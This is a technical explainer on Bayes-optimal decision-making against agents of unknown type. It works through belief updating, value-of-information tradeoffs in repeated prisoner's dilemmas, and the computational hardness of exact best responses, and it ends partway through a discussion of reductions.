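# Bayes-Optimal Play Against Unknown Agents: Definition, Hardness and Approximations

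## What is Bayes-optimal play against unknown agents?

Bayes-optimal play is a way for an agent to choose actions when it is uncertain how other decision-makers will behave. The agent starts with a probability distribution over the ways they might behave, updates it as it observes them, and follows the plan with the highest expected reward under the initial distribution. The idea comes from game theory, the study of choices that affect one another, and computer scientists later adopted it to build machines that must interact with unfamiliar decision-makers.

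Driving is a common example. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) describes an autonomous car that shares the road with human drivers and with cars running another company's software. The car can't control the others and doesn't know in advance how they drive, so it must learn their habits on the way to its destination.

An agent interacting with others is uncertain about how they would respond to each action it might take. On the road, for example, it may not know what another driver would do if it braked, or what that driver would do if it did not. A farmer planting under uncertain weather has a simpler problem, because the weather does not respond to the planting.

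### The game and its parts

The usual setting is a stochastic game. At each step the world is in some state, all participants simultaneously pick an action, and each receives a reward. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and everyone's actions. At a road junction, for example, the state is the position and speed of each car, the actions are to brake, hold speed or accelerate, and a car's reward might be its progress minus a large penalty for a crash. A game with only one state is a repeated game, in which the participants face the same choice every round.

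The history is the record of states and actions so far, and a policy is a rule that maps each history to probabilities over actions. Tit-for-tat, the policy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move, depends only on the previous round. A policy can also depend on the whole history, like that of a driver who lets other cars merge until someone abuses the courtesy and then never does so again. The discounted return is the sum of the agent's rewards, each multiplied by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after two steps counts as 8.1.

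If an agent knew every other agent's policy, it could average over their actions and treat them as a noisy part of the environment. As Zhu and Lin explain, its problem would then be a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker in a world with known probabilities, which ordinary planning methods can solve. If the other agents react to history, the state must include the relevant history. An agent facing unknown agents does not know which of many such processes it is in.

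A type is one hypothesis about another agent's policy. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, treat a type as a black-box program: the history goes in and action probabilities come out. Because each type is a complete policy, it yields predictions even for situations that nobody has yet met, and it may itself be a policy that learns. The prior P is the agent's probability for each type before play begins. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a belief as the other agent acts:

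$$b_t(\theta)=\frac{P(\theta)\,\prod_{k<t}\theta(a_k\mid h_k)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta')\,\prod_{k<t}\theta'(a_k\mid h_k)}$$

Here θ(a_k | h_k) is the probability that type θ gives to the action the other agent took at step k, after history h_k. Suppose a courteous driver yields with probability 0.8, an aggressive one yields with probability 0.2, and the agent starts at even odds. After the driver yields once, the agent's belief in "courteous" is 0.8, and after the driver yields twice it is 0.94. If the driver then refuses to yield, the belief falls back to 0.8.

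This kind of planning problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A single decision-maker cannot see the whole state and has to infer it from observations. Garrido-Merchán (2026) gives a minimal example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, where an object is in one of two rooms and a sensor that is right 85 per cent of the time reports which. If the rooms start out equally likely, one report of "left" raises the probability of the left room to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. The decision-maker only needs to keep track of the current probability of each room.

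The same definition covers unknown agents if their policies are treated as the hidden part of the state. In Zhu and Lin's version, the full state consists of the visible situation and the other agents' policies, and the agent sees only the situation. They also assume that these policies depend only on the current state, which the general definition does not require. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since it rules out opponents who learn during the game.

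### The objective

Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, state the goal for a single game of H steps. In the notation used here it is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\left[\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t+1}\;\middle|\;\pi,\theta\right]\right]$$

where π is the agent's policy, θ now stands for the policies of all the others together, and r is the agent's own reward. In words: draw the others once from the prior, play the whole game against them, add up the rewards, and average over all the draws. A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest such average.

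The maximum is outside the average, so the agent must commit to one policy before it knows who the others are, although that policy may react to everything the agent sees. If the maximum were inside, the formula would give the average value of playing a best response to each θ, as if the agent knew θ beforehand. That value is never lower than the Bayes-optimal value, and the agent usually cannot reach it.

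The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the difference. With the payoffs in Garrido-Merchán's monograph, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent plays three rounds, without discounting, against a stranger who is either a tit-for-tat player (with probability 0.6) or an unconditional defector (with probability 0.4).

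| Agent's policy | Against tit-for-tat | Against the defector | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then adapt | 11 | 2 | 7.4 |
| Defect, then adapt | 10 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Cooperate, cooperate, defect, whatever happens | 11 | 1 | 7.0 |
| Always defect | 7 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Best response with the type revealed in advance | 11 | 3 | 7.8 |

The first policy in the table is Bayes-optimal. The agent cooperates in round one, and the stranger's first move reveals its type. The agent then cooperates once more and defects in the last round against tit-for-tat, or defects twice against the defector. This policy scores 0.4 points less than the last row because the agent doesn't know the type in round one, and no policy can recover that difference.

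The sum in the objective starts at the first step, so it includes reward that the agent earns while still learning. Zintgraf and colleagues call this online return and use it to distinguish their problem from much other work on modelling opponents, which aims for a good response to an opponent the agent already understands. The two aims can lead to different opening moves. Suppose a designer scores only rounds two and three, because round one is for finding out who the stranger is. Against tit-for-tat, the later rounds are worth 8 points if the agent opens with cooperation and 5 if it opens with defection. Against the defector, they are worth 2 either way. The agent should then open with cooperation however unlikely tit-for-tat is. If all three rounds count, it should do so only if the probability of tit-for-tat exceeds one half. At a probability of 0.1, opening with cooperation earns an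 expected 2.9 points and opening with defection earns 3.7.

In this game, the stranger's first move is informative whatever the agent does. In other games, the agent may have to give up immediate reward to learn anything, and a Bayes-optimal policy does so only if it raises expected return within the same game. The standard way to calculate this tradeoff is with a Bellman equation, a recursive formula for long-run value, in which the agent's belief is part of the state.

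The phrase "within a single game" also limits which opponents the definition covers. Zintgraf and colleagues draw new opponents at the start of each game and reset their memory. The definition therefore covers opponents who adapt during a game, but it covers those who carry lessons from one game to the next only if the prior ranges over learning rules and the sum runs over the opponent's whole lifetime. Zintgraf and colleagues also assume that the other agents' policies are drawn independently, so the prior over a group is the product of the priors over its members. This assumption still allows each member to react to what the others have visibly done.

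### Best responses, minimax play and Nash equilibrium

A best response is a policy with the highest expected return against a given policy of the other agents. If the prior puts all its weight on one type, Bayes-optimal play is a best response to that type. If the prior includes several types, a best response to the most likely one can be a poor choice. For example, "cooperate, then adapt" and the fixed sequence "cooperate, cooperate, defect" are both best responses to tit-for-tat, at 11 points each. They differ only after a first-round defection, which tit-for-tat never makes, and adapting to that defection adds 0.4 points in expectation.

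Minimax play uses no prior. The agent assumes that the others will do whatever hurts it most and picks the policy with the best guaranteed return. In the three-round game, always defecting guarantees 3 points, and no policy guarantees more. According to Albrecht and Stone's *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2018), minimax was the dominant approach in chess programs until researchers noticed that real players have biases and limited computing power, and that a program could use those weaknesses to do better than minimax. Zhu and Lin add that the worst-case assumption makes sense in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but traffic is not zero-sum, since other drivers mostly want to get home.

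The guarantee is still useful, but *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), a study of cooperation with unfamiliar partners, points out that a policy fitted to one fixed prior maximizes expected utility only for that prior. If the stranger in the example is certain to be a defector, the Bayes-optimal policy for the 60–40 prior earns 2, while always defecting earns 3. The agent risks one point to gain four against tit-for-tat, and whether that is a good bet depends on how well justified the prior's 0.6 is.

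*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines a Nash equilibrium in the usual way, as a set of policies, one for each participant, in which no participant can raise its own return by switching policy while the others keep theirs. In every Nash equilibrium of the three-round prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in every round. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so cooperating in the second cannot earn cooperation later, and the same reasoning then applies to the first. An agent that follows this equilibrium expects 5.4 points against the prior in the example, two fewer than it could get. It loses those points because the equilibrium analysis excludes a tit-for-tat player who would cooperate in the final round, and the agent thinks it is probably facing one.

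Albrecht and colleagues give three reasons why equilibrium is the wrong target when only one agent is under control. First, it assumes that everyone is perfectly rational with respect to their own payoffs, which is hard to justify for strangers and often false of people. Second, it prescribes a policy for every participant, although the designer can set only one. Third, a game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so reaching one does not guarantee a high payoff. The choice of which side of the road to drive on, for example, has two equilibria, everyone on the left and everyone on the right, and a visitor who has computed both must still observe which one the other drivers follow.

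### Bayesian games and the shared prior

The word "type" comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) complained that game theory dealt almost exclusively with players who knew the full rules, including one another's payoffs. Games without this knowledge were hard to analyze because they led to an infinite regress of beliefs. If two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs, the first firm's price depends on what it believes about the second's costs, on what it believes the second believes about the first's costs, and so on.

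Harsanyi avoided the regress by imagining a lottery before play begins, in which nature draws a type for each player that fixes its costs, resources and information. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the odds of the lottery. The firms then know the rules of the game but not the full result of the lottery, and game theory already had tools for analyzing such games. The model's solution concept is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player, whatever its type, does the best it can against the policies of the others, weighing their possible types by the odds of the lottery.

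Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which an established firm faces a possible entrant that is strong with probability 0.6 and weak otherwise. The firm cannot tell which. Fighting a strong entrant earns the firm −1, fighting a weak one earns it 2, and accommodating either earns it 1. If both kinds enter, fighting earns 0.2 on average and accommodating earns 1, so the firm accommodates. Both kinds do best to enter if the firm accommodates, so these strategies form an equilibrium.

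Now suppose that we control only the established firm, and that its records of earlier cases show strong entrants staying away and weak ones coming in. Any entrant that comes in is then weak, so fighting earns 2, accommodating earns 1, and the Bayes-optimal move is to fight. Equilibrium rules out this pattern because a strong entrant gives up at least 1 point by staying away, but a prior can include it. Both calculations weigh types by probability, but an equilibrium calculation derives what each type does from the assumption that everyone optimises, whereas a Bayes-optimal one takes it from the prior, whatever the prior's source.

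Bayes-optimal play does not require a common prior either, whereas Harsanyi's lottery works only if the players' separate beliefs all derive from one distribution that everybody knows. Harsanyi called such games consistent and showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* that the underlying distribution is then essentially unique. He also discussed inconsistent games, where no such distribution exists. Albrecht and colleagues report, from a conversation with the game theorist Reinhard Selten, that the common prior was the controversial part at the time, because people questioned why players should know the true odds of each other's types. This problem does not arise when we control a single agent, because only that agent's own prior appears in the objective. The other agents may hold different priors or may not reason in terms of probability at all.

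Some game theorists think this freedom discards too much information. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argued for treating beliefs about opponents as ordinary subjective probabilities and criticised the field's search for "solution concepts". Harsanyi replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, that they were ignoring important information, that the players are rational and expect each other to be. His objection is valid against an agent that ignores this information, but a prior can include it. An agent with reason to think its opponents rational can give most of its weight to types that respond well to incentives. Harsanyi's fallback argument was similar. He held that equilibrium theory helps players form reasonable expectations even about imperfectly rational opponents.

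Learning about opponents from their past play is older than Harsanyi's types. Albrecht and Stone trace it to fictitious play, from 1951, in which each player treats the frequencies of the other's past actions as the other's strategy. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) contains the best-known result about the Bayesian version, that players whose beliefs are compatible with the truth eventually play an equilibrium of the repeated game. Game theorists mostly studied where a whole group of such learners ends up, while the computer scientists who took up the method studied how high a payoff one learner could get.

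Work on unknown agents builds on Bayesian reinforcement learning, a single-agent theory that puts a prior on the unknown workings of an environment and looks for the policy with the highest expected return while the agent learns about it. Garrido-Merchán observes that the theory's central construction, which makes the unknown a hidden part of the state, is Harsanyi's lottery with one player. Hoang and Low (2013), in *A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents*, credit Chalkiadakis and Boutilier with first applying this approach to self-interested agents of unknown behaviour, in 2003, though with a short-sighted estimate of the value of information instead of the Bayes-optimal policy. Hoang and Low derived the optimal policy for a broad class of priors and called the framework Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning, a name that Zintgraf and colleagues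 also use.

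## When is it worth paying to learn about another agent?

In the three-round prisoner's dilemma, the stranger's first move revealed its type whatever the agent did, so the agent gave up nothing to learn it. Often an agent does have to give something up. A driver who wants to know whether the car in the next lane will make room has to start moving over, and a shop that wants to know whether its rival will match a price cut has to cut its price. Whether the test is worthwhile depends on what the agent would do with the answer and how much of the game is left.

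### Replacing the history with a belief

There are too many possible histories to plan for each one separately. Two players with two actions each can produce more than a million different ten-round games. But a planner needs only the current state of the game, s, and the agent's current belief, b. Together they are a sufficient statistic, which means that the rest of the history adds nothing to the agent's predictions. Zhu and Lin take this result from the theory of POMDPs.

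Suppose that the agent is in state s with belief b and is considering action a. Write o for the action that the other agent takes at the same moment. The agent's probability for o is the average of the types' predictions, weighted by the belief:

$$\Pr(o\mid s,b)=\sum_{\theta}b(\theta)\,\theta(o\mid s)$$

The rules of the game then determine the reward and the odds of each next state from s, a and o. Once the agent has seen o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

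$$b^{o}(\theta)=\frac{b(\theta)\,\theta(o\mid s)}{\sum_{\theta'}b(\theta')\,\theta'(o\mid s)}$$

This is the earlier formula for the belief, but b already contains every factor of the product except the last. The agent's own action a does not appear because the agent chose it without knowing the type, so the choice is not evidence about the type.

These calculations depend on the past only through s and b. If two histories end in the same pair, the odds for the next step are the same after both, and each outcome leads to the same new pair. The same holds at every later step, so any plan gives the same odds for the rest of the game after either history, and the same plan is best after both.

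The argument requires that each type's prediction depend on s alone. Tit-for-tat responds to the agent's last move, so s has to include that move. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, add a summary of the history to the state for this reason. The summary must be detailed enough to predict the other agents under every strategy the agent considers possible. If the agent thinks its opponent looks back two rounds, it has to remember two rounds. From here on, s includes whatever the types respond to. If a type responds to every detail of the past, s is as long as the history.

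### The Bellman equation over beliefs

Let V(s, b) be the highest expected discounted return that the agent can obtain from state s onwards when its belief is b. It satisfies

$$V(s,b)=\max_{a}\sum_{\theta}b(\theta)\sum_{o}\theta(o\mid s)\Big[R(s,a,o)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a,o)\,V(s',b^{o})\Big]$$

The term in square brackets is the agent's expected return if it plays a and the other agent plays o. R(s, a, o) is the immediate reward, and T(s′ | s, a, o) is the probability that the game moves to state s′. V(s′, bᵒ) is the value of continuing from s′ with the revised belief, and γ discounts that value by one step. The two sums in front of the bracket average over the other agent's type and over that type's possible actions. The agent picks the action with the highest average.

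Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, whose version also covers uncertainty about the rules of the game, describe an action's value as having two parts: its expected value under the current belief and the value of the change it makes to that belief. The second part is called the value of information. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) defines it for a single learner as the expected improvement in future decisions from what the learner finds out by exploring. The equation accounts for this value through the updated belief bᵒ, with no separate bonus for exploring. If b replaced bᵒ, the agent would plan as if it were never going to learn anything.

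Information has value only if it might change what the agent does. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier measure what the agent would gain by learning the true value of one of its actions. It gains if its favourite action turns out to be worse than the runner-up, or if another action turns out to be better than the favourite. Otherwise it does not change its choice, and the gain is zero.

Other agents also complicate exploration because, unlike a passive environment, they may respond to being tested. Defecting against a tit-for-tat player reveals its type and provokes it to defect in the next round. The equation accounts for the provocation through s′ and for the information gained through bᵒ.

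### Why the agent can't simply average the types

A tempting shortcut is to merge all the types into one composite opponent that plays each action with the prior-weighted average of the types' probabilities:

$$\omega(o\mid s)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\,\theta(o\mid s)$$

The composite is a single known policy, so finding a best response to it means solving an ordinary Markov decision process. But the composite in effect draws a new type at every step, so it is the wrong model of a real opponent, which keeps the same type throughout.

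Suppose a driver is equally likely to be courteous or aggressive, and yields with probability 0.8 if courteous and 0.2 if aggressive. A composite driver that averages the two types yields with probability 0.5 at each encounter, so it yields twice in a row with probability 0.25. The real driver yields twice in a row with probability 0.34, the average of 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.2² = 0.04. The composite gives the correct probability for the first encounter but understates the chance that a driver who has yielded once will yield again, because yielding is evidence that the driver is courteous.

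Zhu and Lin (2026), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, prove the general point as Theorem 3.3. In a game with several states, an agent's expected return against a type drawn once from the prior need not equal its return against the composite. The proof in the full version of the paper (2025) compares the two Bellman equations for a fixed policy of the agent. Write V_θ for the policy's value against type θ. When the type is fixed, the future part of the equation contains

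$$\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\,\theta(o\mid s)\,V_{\theta}(s')$$

so the type that chose today's action is also the type that the agent will face tomorrow. In the composite's equation, the averaged probability of o multiplies a single value for s′, and this link between today and tomorrow disappears. The full version adds that the two returns can also differ in a repeated game, which has only one state, if the types have memory, as tit-for-tat does.

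Zhu and Lin make an exception for repeated games against types without memory, where they find the two returns equal. But their proof assumes that the agent's policy also ignores the history, and the exception fails for an agent that learns. In a simple guessing game, the other player is equally likely to be one who always shows heads or one who always shows tails, and the agent earns 1 for each correct guess. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that copies what it saw in the first round earns 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 on average. Against the composite, which tosses a fair coin every round, no policy earns more than 5 on average.

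### Testing for an unconditional cooperator

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is small enough to solve completely. The payoffs are still 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The game now goes on forever with γ = 0.9, so a reward of r in every round is worth 10r. The other player either always cooperates, with probability q, or plays tit-for-tat, with probability 1 − q.

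If the agent knew it faced an unconditional cooperator, it would defect in every round and earn 50. If it knew it faced tit-for-tat, it would always cooperate and earn 30, because defecting forever earns only 5 + 9 = 14 and alternating between defection and cooperation earns about 26.3.

As long as the agent cooperates, both types also cooperate, so the agent learns nothing and begins the next round in the same position. So if cooperating is optimal in round one, it is optimal in every later round, for a total of 30. Otherwise the agent should defect at once, since waiting only delays the benefit.

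The players move simultaneously, so the agent sees the response to a round-one defection only at the end of round two, after it has chosen its own round-two move. This leaves two ways to run the test.

The cautious way is to defect once and then cooperate until the response is visible. Against the unconditional cooperator, the agent earns 5 in round one and 3 in round two, then defects forever:

$$5+0.9\times 3+0.81\times 50=48.2$$

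Against tit-for-tat, the agent earns 5, then 0 while the other player retaliates. By cooperating in round two, it has already made peace, and mutual cooperation resumes in round three:

$$5+0.9\times 0+0.81\times 30=29.3$$

The bolder way is to defect in both rounds. This earns the full 50 against the unconditional cooperator. Against tit-for-tat, round two is now a mutual defection worth 1, and the agent has a second retaliation coming. Its best course is to cooperate through round three for nothing and return to mutual cooperation in round four, a continuation worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 as of round three:

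$$5+0.9\times 1+0.81\times 27=27.77$$

| Plan | Against the cooperator | Against tit-for-tat | Expected return | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate forever | 30 | 30 | 30 | q < 0.037 |
| Defect once, cooperate until the response is visible | 48.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 + 18.9q | 0.037 < q < 0.46 |
| Defect twice, then adapt | 50 | 27.77 | 27.77 + 22.23q | q > 0.46 |
| Type revealed in advance | 50 | 30 | 30 + 20q | (not available) |

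The exact switching points are q = 1/27 and q = 17/37. A defection is justified once the chance that the other player is an unconditional cooperator exceeds about 3.7 per cent. Testing a tit-for-tat player loses only 0.7 points, because that player returns to cooperating after the tester does. Finding an unconditional cooperator gains 18.2 points more than cooperating would.

At q = 0.2 the cautious test is optimal and earns 33.08, but only because the agent uses what it learns. If it defected once and then cooperated forever, whatever the response, it would earn 29.84, which is 0.16 less than if it had never defected. Acting on the response adds 3.24 points, because with probability 0.2 the agent finds a cooperator and switches to defection, which is worth 20 more points from round three onwards, or 16.2 after discounting.

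At q = 0.2, an agent that knew the type in advance would earn 34 on average, 0.92 points more than one that has to learn it. The learning agent loses 0.7 points if it provokes a tit-for-tat player (probability 0.8) and 1.8 points if it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator in round two (probability 0.2). An agent that planned against the composite opponent would lose more, since it would cooperate forever and earn 30.

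### An opponent that never forgives

Now replace tit-for-tat with a grim trigger, a policy that cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects forever. The agent can't repair the damage after a test. Once it has defected, its best move in every later round is to defect again, because the grim trigger no longer rewards cooperation and the unconditional cooperator never punishes defection. Defecting earns 14 against the grim trigger and 50 against the cooperator, so its expected return is

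$$14(1-q)+50q=14+36q$$

Cooperating forever still earns 30, so defection pays only if q is above 4/9, or about 0.44. With tit-for-tat, the threshold was 0.037.

When q is below 4/9, the Bayes-optimal agent cooperates forever and never learns which type it is playing. At q = 0.4, for instance, cooperating earns 30, while defecting would earn 28.4 on average. If the agent knew the type, it would earn 38 on average, but no policy can reach that figure, because the only way to learn the type is to defect, which the grim trigger punishes. The agent's belief also stays at 0.4, even if that was a bad estimate, because it never sees any evidence that could correct it.

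The information also has no value above 4/9. The agent learns the type once it has defected, but it keeps defecting whatever it learns. It defects because the gamble is favourable on the odds it already has, and it would do so even if it could never see the other player's moves.

Patience has opposite effects in the two games. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the future ten times as important. Against tit-for-tat, the threshold for testing falls from 3.7 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, because the learner bears the loss from testing once and can use the answer for much longer. Against the grim trigger, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2γ), which rises from 0.44 to 0.49 because the punishment also lasts longer. So the common advice that a patient learner should explore more holds only if the learner can recover from its experiments.

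Chakraborty and Stone (2008), in *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, use the same two opponents to show that no learner can be sure of learning to play optimally against both unless it can restart the game. Their algorithm explores by assuming that, in situations it has not yet met, the opponent will do whatever suits the learner best, so it tends to seek out those situations. They prove that it eventually plays optimally against an opponent with limited memory if every situation can be reached from every other. A grim trigger violates that condition, and an optimistic learner would defect against it and end up in permanent mutual defection. A Bayes-optimal agent avoids this outcome if it assigns a high enough probability to a grim trigger, but it will then sometimes cooperate forever with a player it could have exploited.

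Chakraborty and Stone give an example of an interaction that restarts, in which an auctioneer sells one item after another to the same pool of bidders. A bid is irrevocable, but the next sale starts afresh. A restart makes information more valuable because the agent can use it in a new game that its earlier actions have not affected. Suppose that the agent plays the grim-trigger game twice against the same type, that the opponent forgets the first game, and that both games count equally. Defecting in the first game earns 14 + 36q there and 30 + 20q in the second, where the agent knows the type. Cooperating throughout earns 60. Defecting in the first game is therefore better when q is above 2/7, or about 0.29. For q between 0.29 and 0.44, the agent defects only because of what it will know in the second game.

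### Risky exploration in experiments

David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch studied this tradeoff in the 1990s with opponents that Zhu and Lin describe as deterministic finite automata. Such an automaton has a fixed number of internal states, each of which prescribes an action, and the other player's moves determine which state comes next. Tit-for-tat has one state for cooperating and one for defecting, and the agent can move it back and forth between them. A grim trigger also has two states, but no move by the agent leads out of the defecting one. Exploring an unknown automaton is risky because one experimental move may put it into a defecting state that it never leaves.

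In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1997), the agent learns a model of its rival during play and tries out moves to improve the model. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it did better than non-adaptive agents and reinforcement learners, and exploration could improve its results significantly. Carmel and Markovitch (1998) replaced the single model with a probability distribution over several, and evaluated each action by its long-run effect on both expected reward and knowledge of the opponent, as in the Bellman equation above. Because the agent averages over the models, it takes into account that a defection that looks harmless under the most likely model may be ruinous under another. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for finding an almost optimal exploration strategy, which outperformed other ways of exploring in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

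Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested a similar idea on cooperation. In their penalty game, two players with identical payoffs each choose one of three actions. They can coordinate on a reward of 10 in two ways and on a reward of 2 in one way. If each player aims for a different 10, both are penalized. Some earlier learning methods used optimistic exploration to reach a 10. When the penalty averaged 20, these methods succeeded in nearly all of 30 runs, but incurred so many penalties on the way that two approximate Bayesian learners accumulated much more discounted reward. One of the Bayesian learners, which looked only one step ahead, settled on the reward of 2 in 16 of the 30 runs.

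With a penalty of 100, the contrast was sharper. Bayesian learners with good prior information about the rewards settled for the payoff of 2 in 22 and 23 of their 30 runs, yet earned far more total discounted reward than methods that reached a payoff of 10 every time. Since a Bayes-optimal agent maximises total discounted reward, these learners were right to stop looking, even though they had failed to learn the game if judged only by where they ended up.

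These experiments are weaker evidence about learning other agents' policies than about giving up reward to explore in general. The players were also uncertain about the rewards, so much of their exploration was about the game itself. Each learner played against another of the same kind, and the Bayesian learners modelled their partners by the frequencies of the partners' past actions. Such a model can't represent a partner who retaliates, so the Bayesian learners ignored the effect that separates tit-for-tat from a grim trigger. With the smaller penalty and a discount factor of 0.75, a general-purpose learning method called WoLF-PHC did better than one of the Bayesian learners, which failed to settle on any equilibrium in five runs and settled on the equilibrium with a reward of 2 in four others.

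## Why is the exact solution hard to compute?

The test for an unconditional cooperator required comparing only three plans, which is easy by hand. That game had one opponent, two types and no changing state. With more opponents, more types and a changing state, the exact calculation soon becomes too large for any computer, and no shortcut is likely to work in general.

### What grows

A belief over two types is a single number between 0 and 1, so the Bellman equation has to hold at infinitely many points. Restricting each probability to whole percentages would leave 101 points for two types, about 4.6 million for five and more than 4 trillion for ten.

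Although there is a continuum of possible beliefs, a finite list of plans describes the optimal value at every belief when the horizon is finite. A complete plan specifies how the agent reacts to everything it might see. Its expected return is the average of its returns against each type, weighted by the belief, so it is a straight line as a function of the belief. The three plans in the cooperator example give three such lines, and the optimal value at any belief is the highest of the three. Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012), in *MOMDPs*, credit Edward Sondik with the general result that the optimal value over a finite horizon always has this shape.

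The list of deterministic policies can be very long. In the three-round prisoner's dilemma, a policy specifies one action for round one, one for each of the two moves the agent may have seen by round two, and one for each of the four sequences it may have seen by round three. Seven choices between two actions make 2⁷ = 128 policies. Five rounds allow 2³¹, or about 2 billion, and ten rounds allow 2¹⁰²³, which has 308 digits. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the general bound |A| to the power |O|ᵏ, for |A| actions, |O| observations and k steps, so the exponent itself grows exponentially with the horizon. Planning with beliefs doesn't remove the problem because, as Garrido-Merchán puts it, the belief summarises the exponential space of histories but does not shrink it.

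Adding other agents also makes the problem harder. If each of ten drivers may be any of five types, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations of types. An agent whose prior treats the drivers as independent can keep a separate belief about each one, for a total of 50 probabilities, because a driver's moves are evidence about that driver alone. But it can't plan for each driver separately, since the next state depends on what all of them do. In Garrido-Merchán's example with ten agents, the joint actions outnumber a single agent's actions by about two million to one. Types that hold beliefs about the agent add further computation.

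### Automata in repeated games

A problem can be easy to solve even if it has an enormous number of possible solutions. For example, a navigation program quickly finds the shortest of the many routes on a road map. Computer scientists call a problem easy if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are slow to find. PSPACE, which includes all of NP, contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest in PSPACE, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for every other problem in the class. Some problems are undecidable, which means that no program answers every instance correctly.

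Early work on best responses was about repeated games against finite automata such as tit-for-tat. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, found that computing a best response to known automata takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but is difficult otherwise. The agent can treat the joint internal state of all the automata as the state of a Markov decision process, but the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of automata. Ten two-state automata have 1,024 joint states, and thirty have more than a billion.

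Uncertainty has a similar effect even with one opponent. Finding a best response is difficult when the opponent's automaton is drawn from a probability distribution, but it takes polynomial time again if the number of possible automata is fixed in advance. For each candidate automaton, the agent can record either the state it would now be in or that the opponent's moves have ruled it out. A two-state candidate therefore has three possible entries, so three such candidates allow at most 3³ = 27 combined records, while twenty allow up to about 3.5 billion.

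An automaton always has a best response that is itself an automaton, and a computer program can find it. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) shows that no similar guarantee holds when the opponent can be any program. In a large class of discounted repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some policies that a program can carry out have no best response that a program can carry out.

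A simpler game shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent's moves, 0 or 1, have no direct effect on its reward, and the opponent has a numbered list of all computer programs. The opponent treats the agent's move in round n as a guess at the output of program n. It then starts that program and runs it a few steps at a time alongside the earlier ones. Whenever a program stops with output 0 or 1, the opponent rewards the agent if its guess about that program was right. A computer could play as this opponent, because it only has to wait for programs to stop. But a best response must guess correctly for every program that ever stops with 0 or 1, and no program can do that. If one could, another program could compute the guess about itself and output the opposite.

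The failure in this example depends on demanding an exact optimum, not on a wide prior, since the agent knows the opponent's policy perfectly. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of up to 5 per round, an agent that ignores everything after round 44 loses less than 0.5 points out of a possible 50. A 44-round game is finite, so a computer can solve it in principle, but with two actions per player it has about 3 × 10²⁶ histories.

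### Which reduction proves hardness?

Zhu and Lin study stochastic games in which each type has constant memory, meaning its actions depend only on the current state and the last K rounds. For tit-for-tat, K is 1. They prove that an agent facing one known policy of this kind needs to remember at most K rounds. If the agent instead has a prior over several such policies, a best response may need unlimited memory, because evidence from any earlier round can affect the agent's belief.

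Zhu and Lin use reductions to measure how hard that best response is to compute. A reduction from problem A to problem B rewrites every instance of A as an instance of B, so any method for solving B also solves A. If the rewriting is quick, A is no harder than B. A quick reduction from a known hard problem to a new one therefore proves that the new one is also hard.

Zhu and Lin's first reduction is the familiar step of treating the unknown policies as the hidden state of a POMDP. The agent can then use any POMDP algorithm, but the reduction doesn't prove that computing a best response is hard, because ordinary Markov decision processes are also special cases of POMDPs and are easy to solve. The complexity results for POMDPs therefore don't carry over to best responses, although Zhu and Lin remark that they do when introducing the reduction in the full version of their paper. In particular,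 Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that solving infinite-horizon POMDPs exactly is undecidable, but the reduction does not extend that result to best responses.

The second reduction goes in the direction that proves hardness. It starts from a contextual Markov decision process, in which a hidden context, drawn at random once at the start, determines how the visible state changes. Zhu and Lin replace the context with a second player who has one memoryless policy for each context. A method for computing best responses to this player would therefore also solve the contextual Markov decision process.

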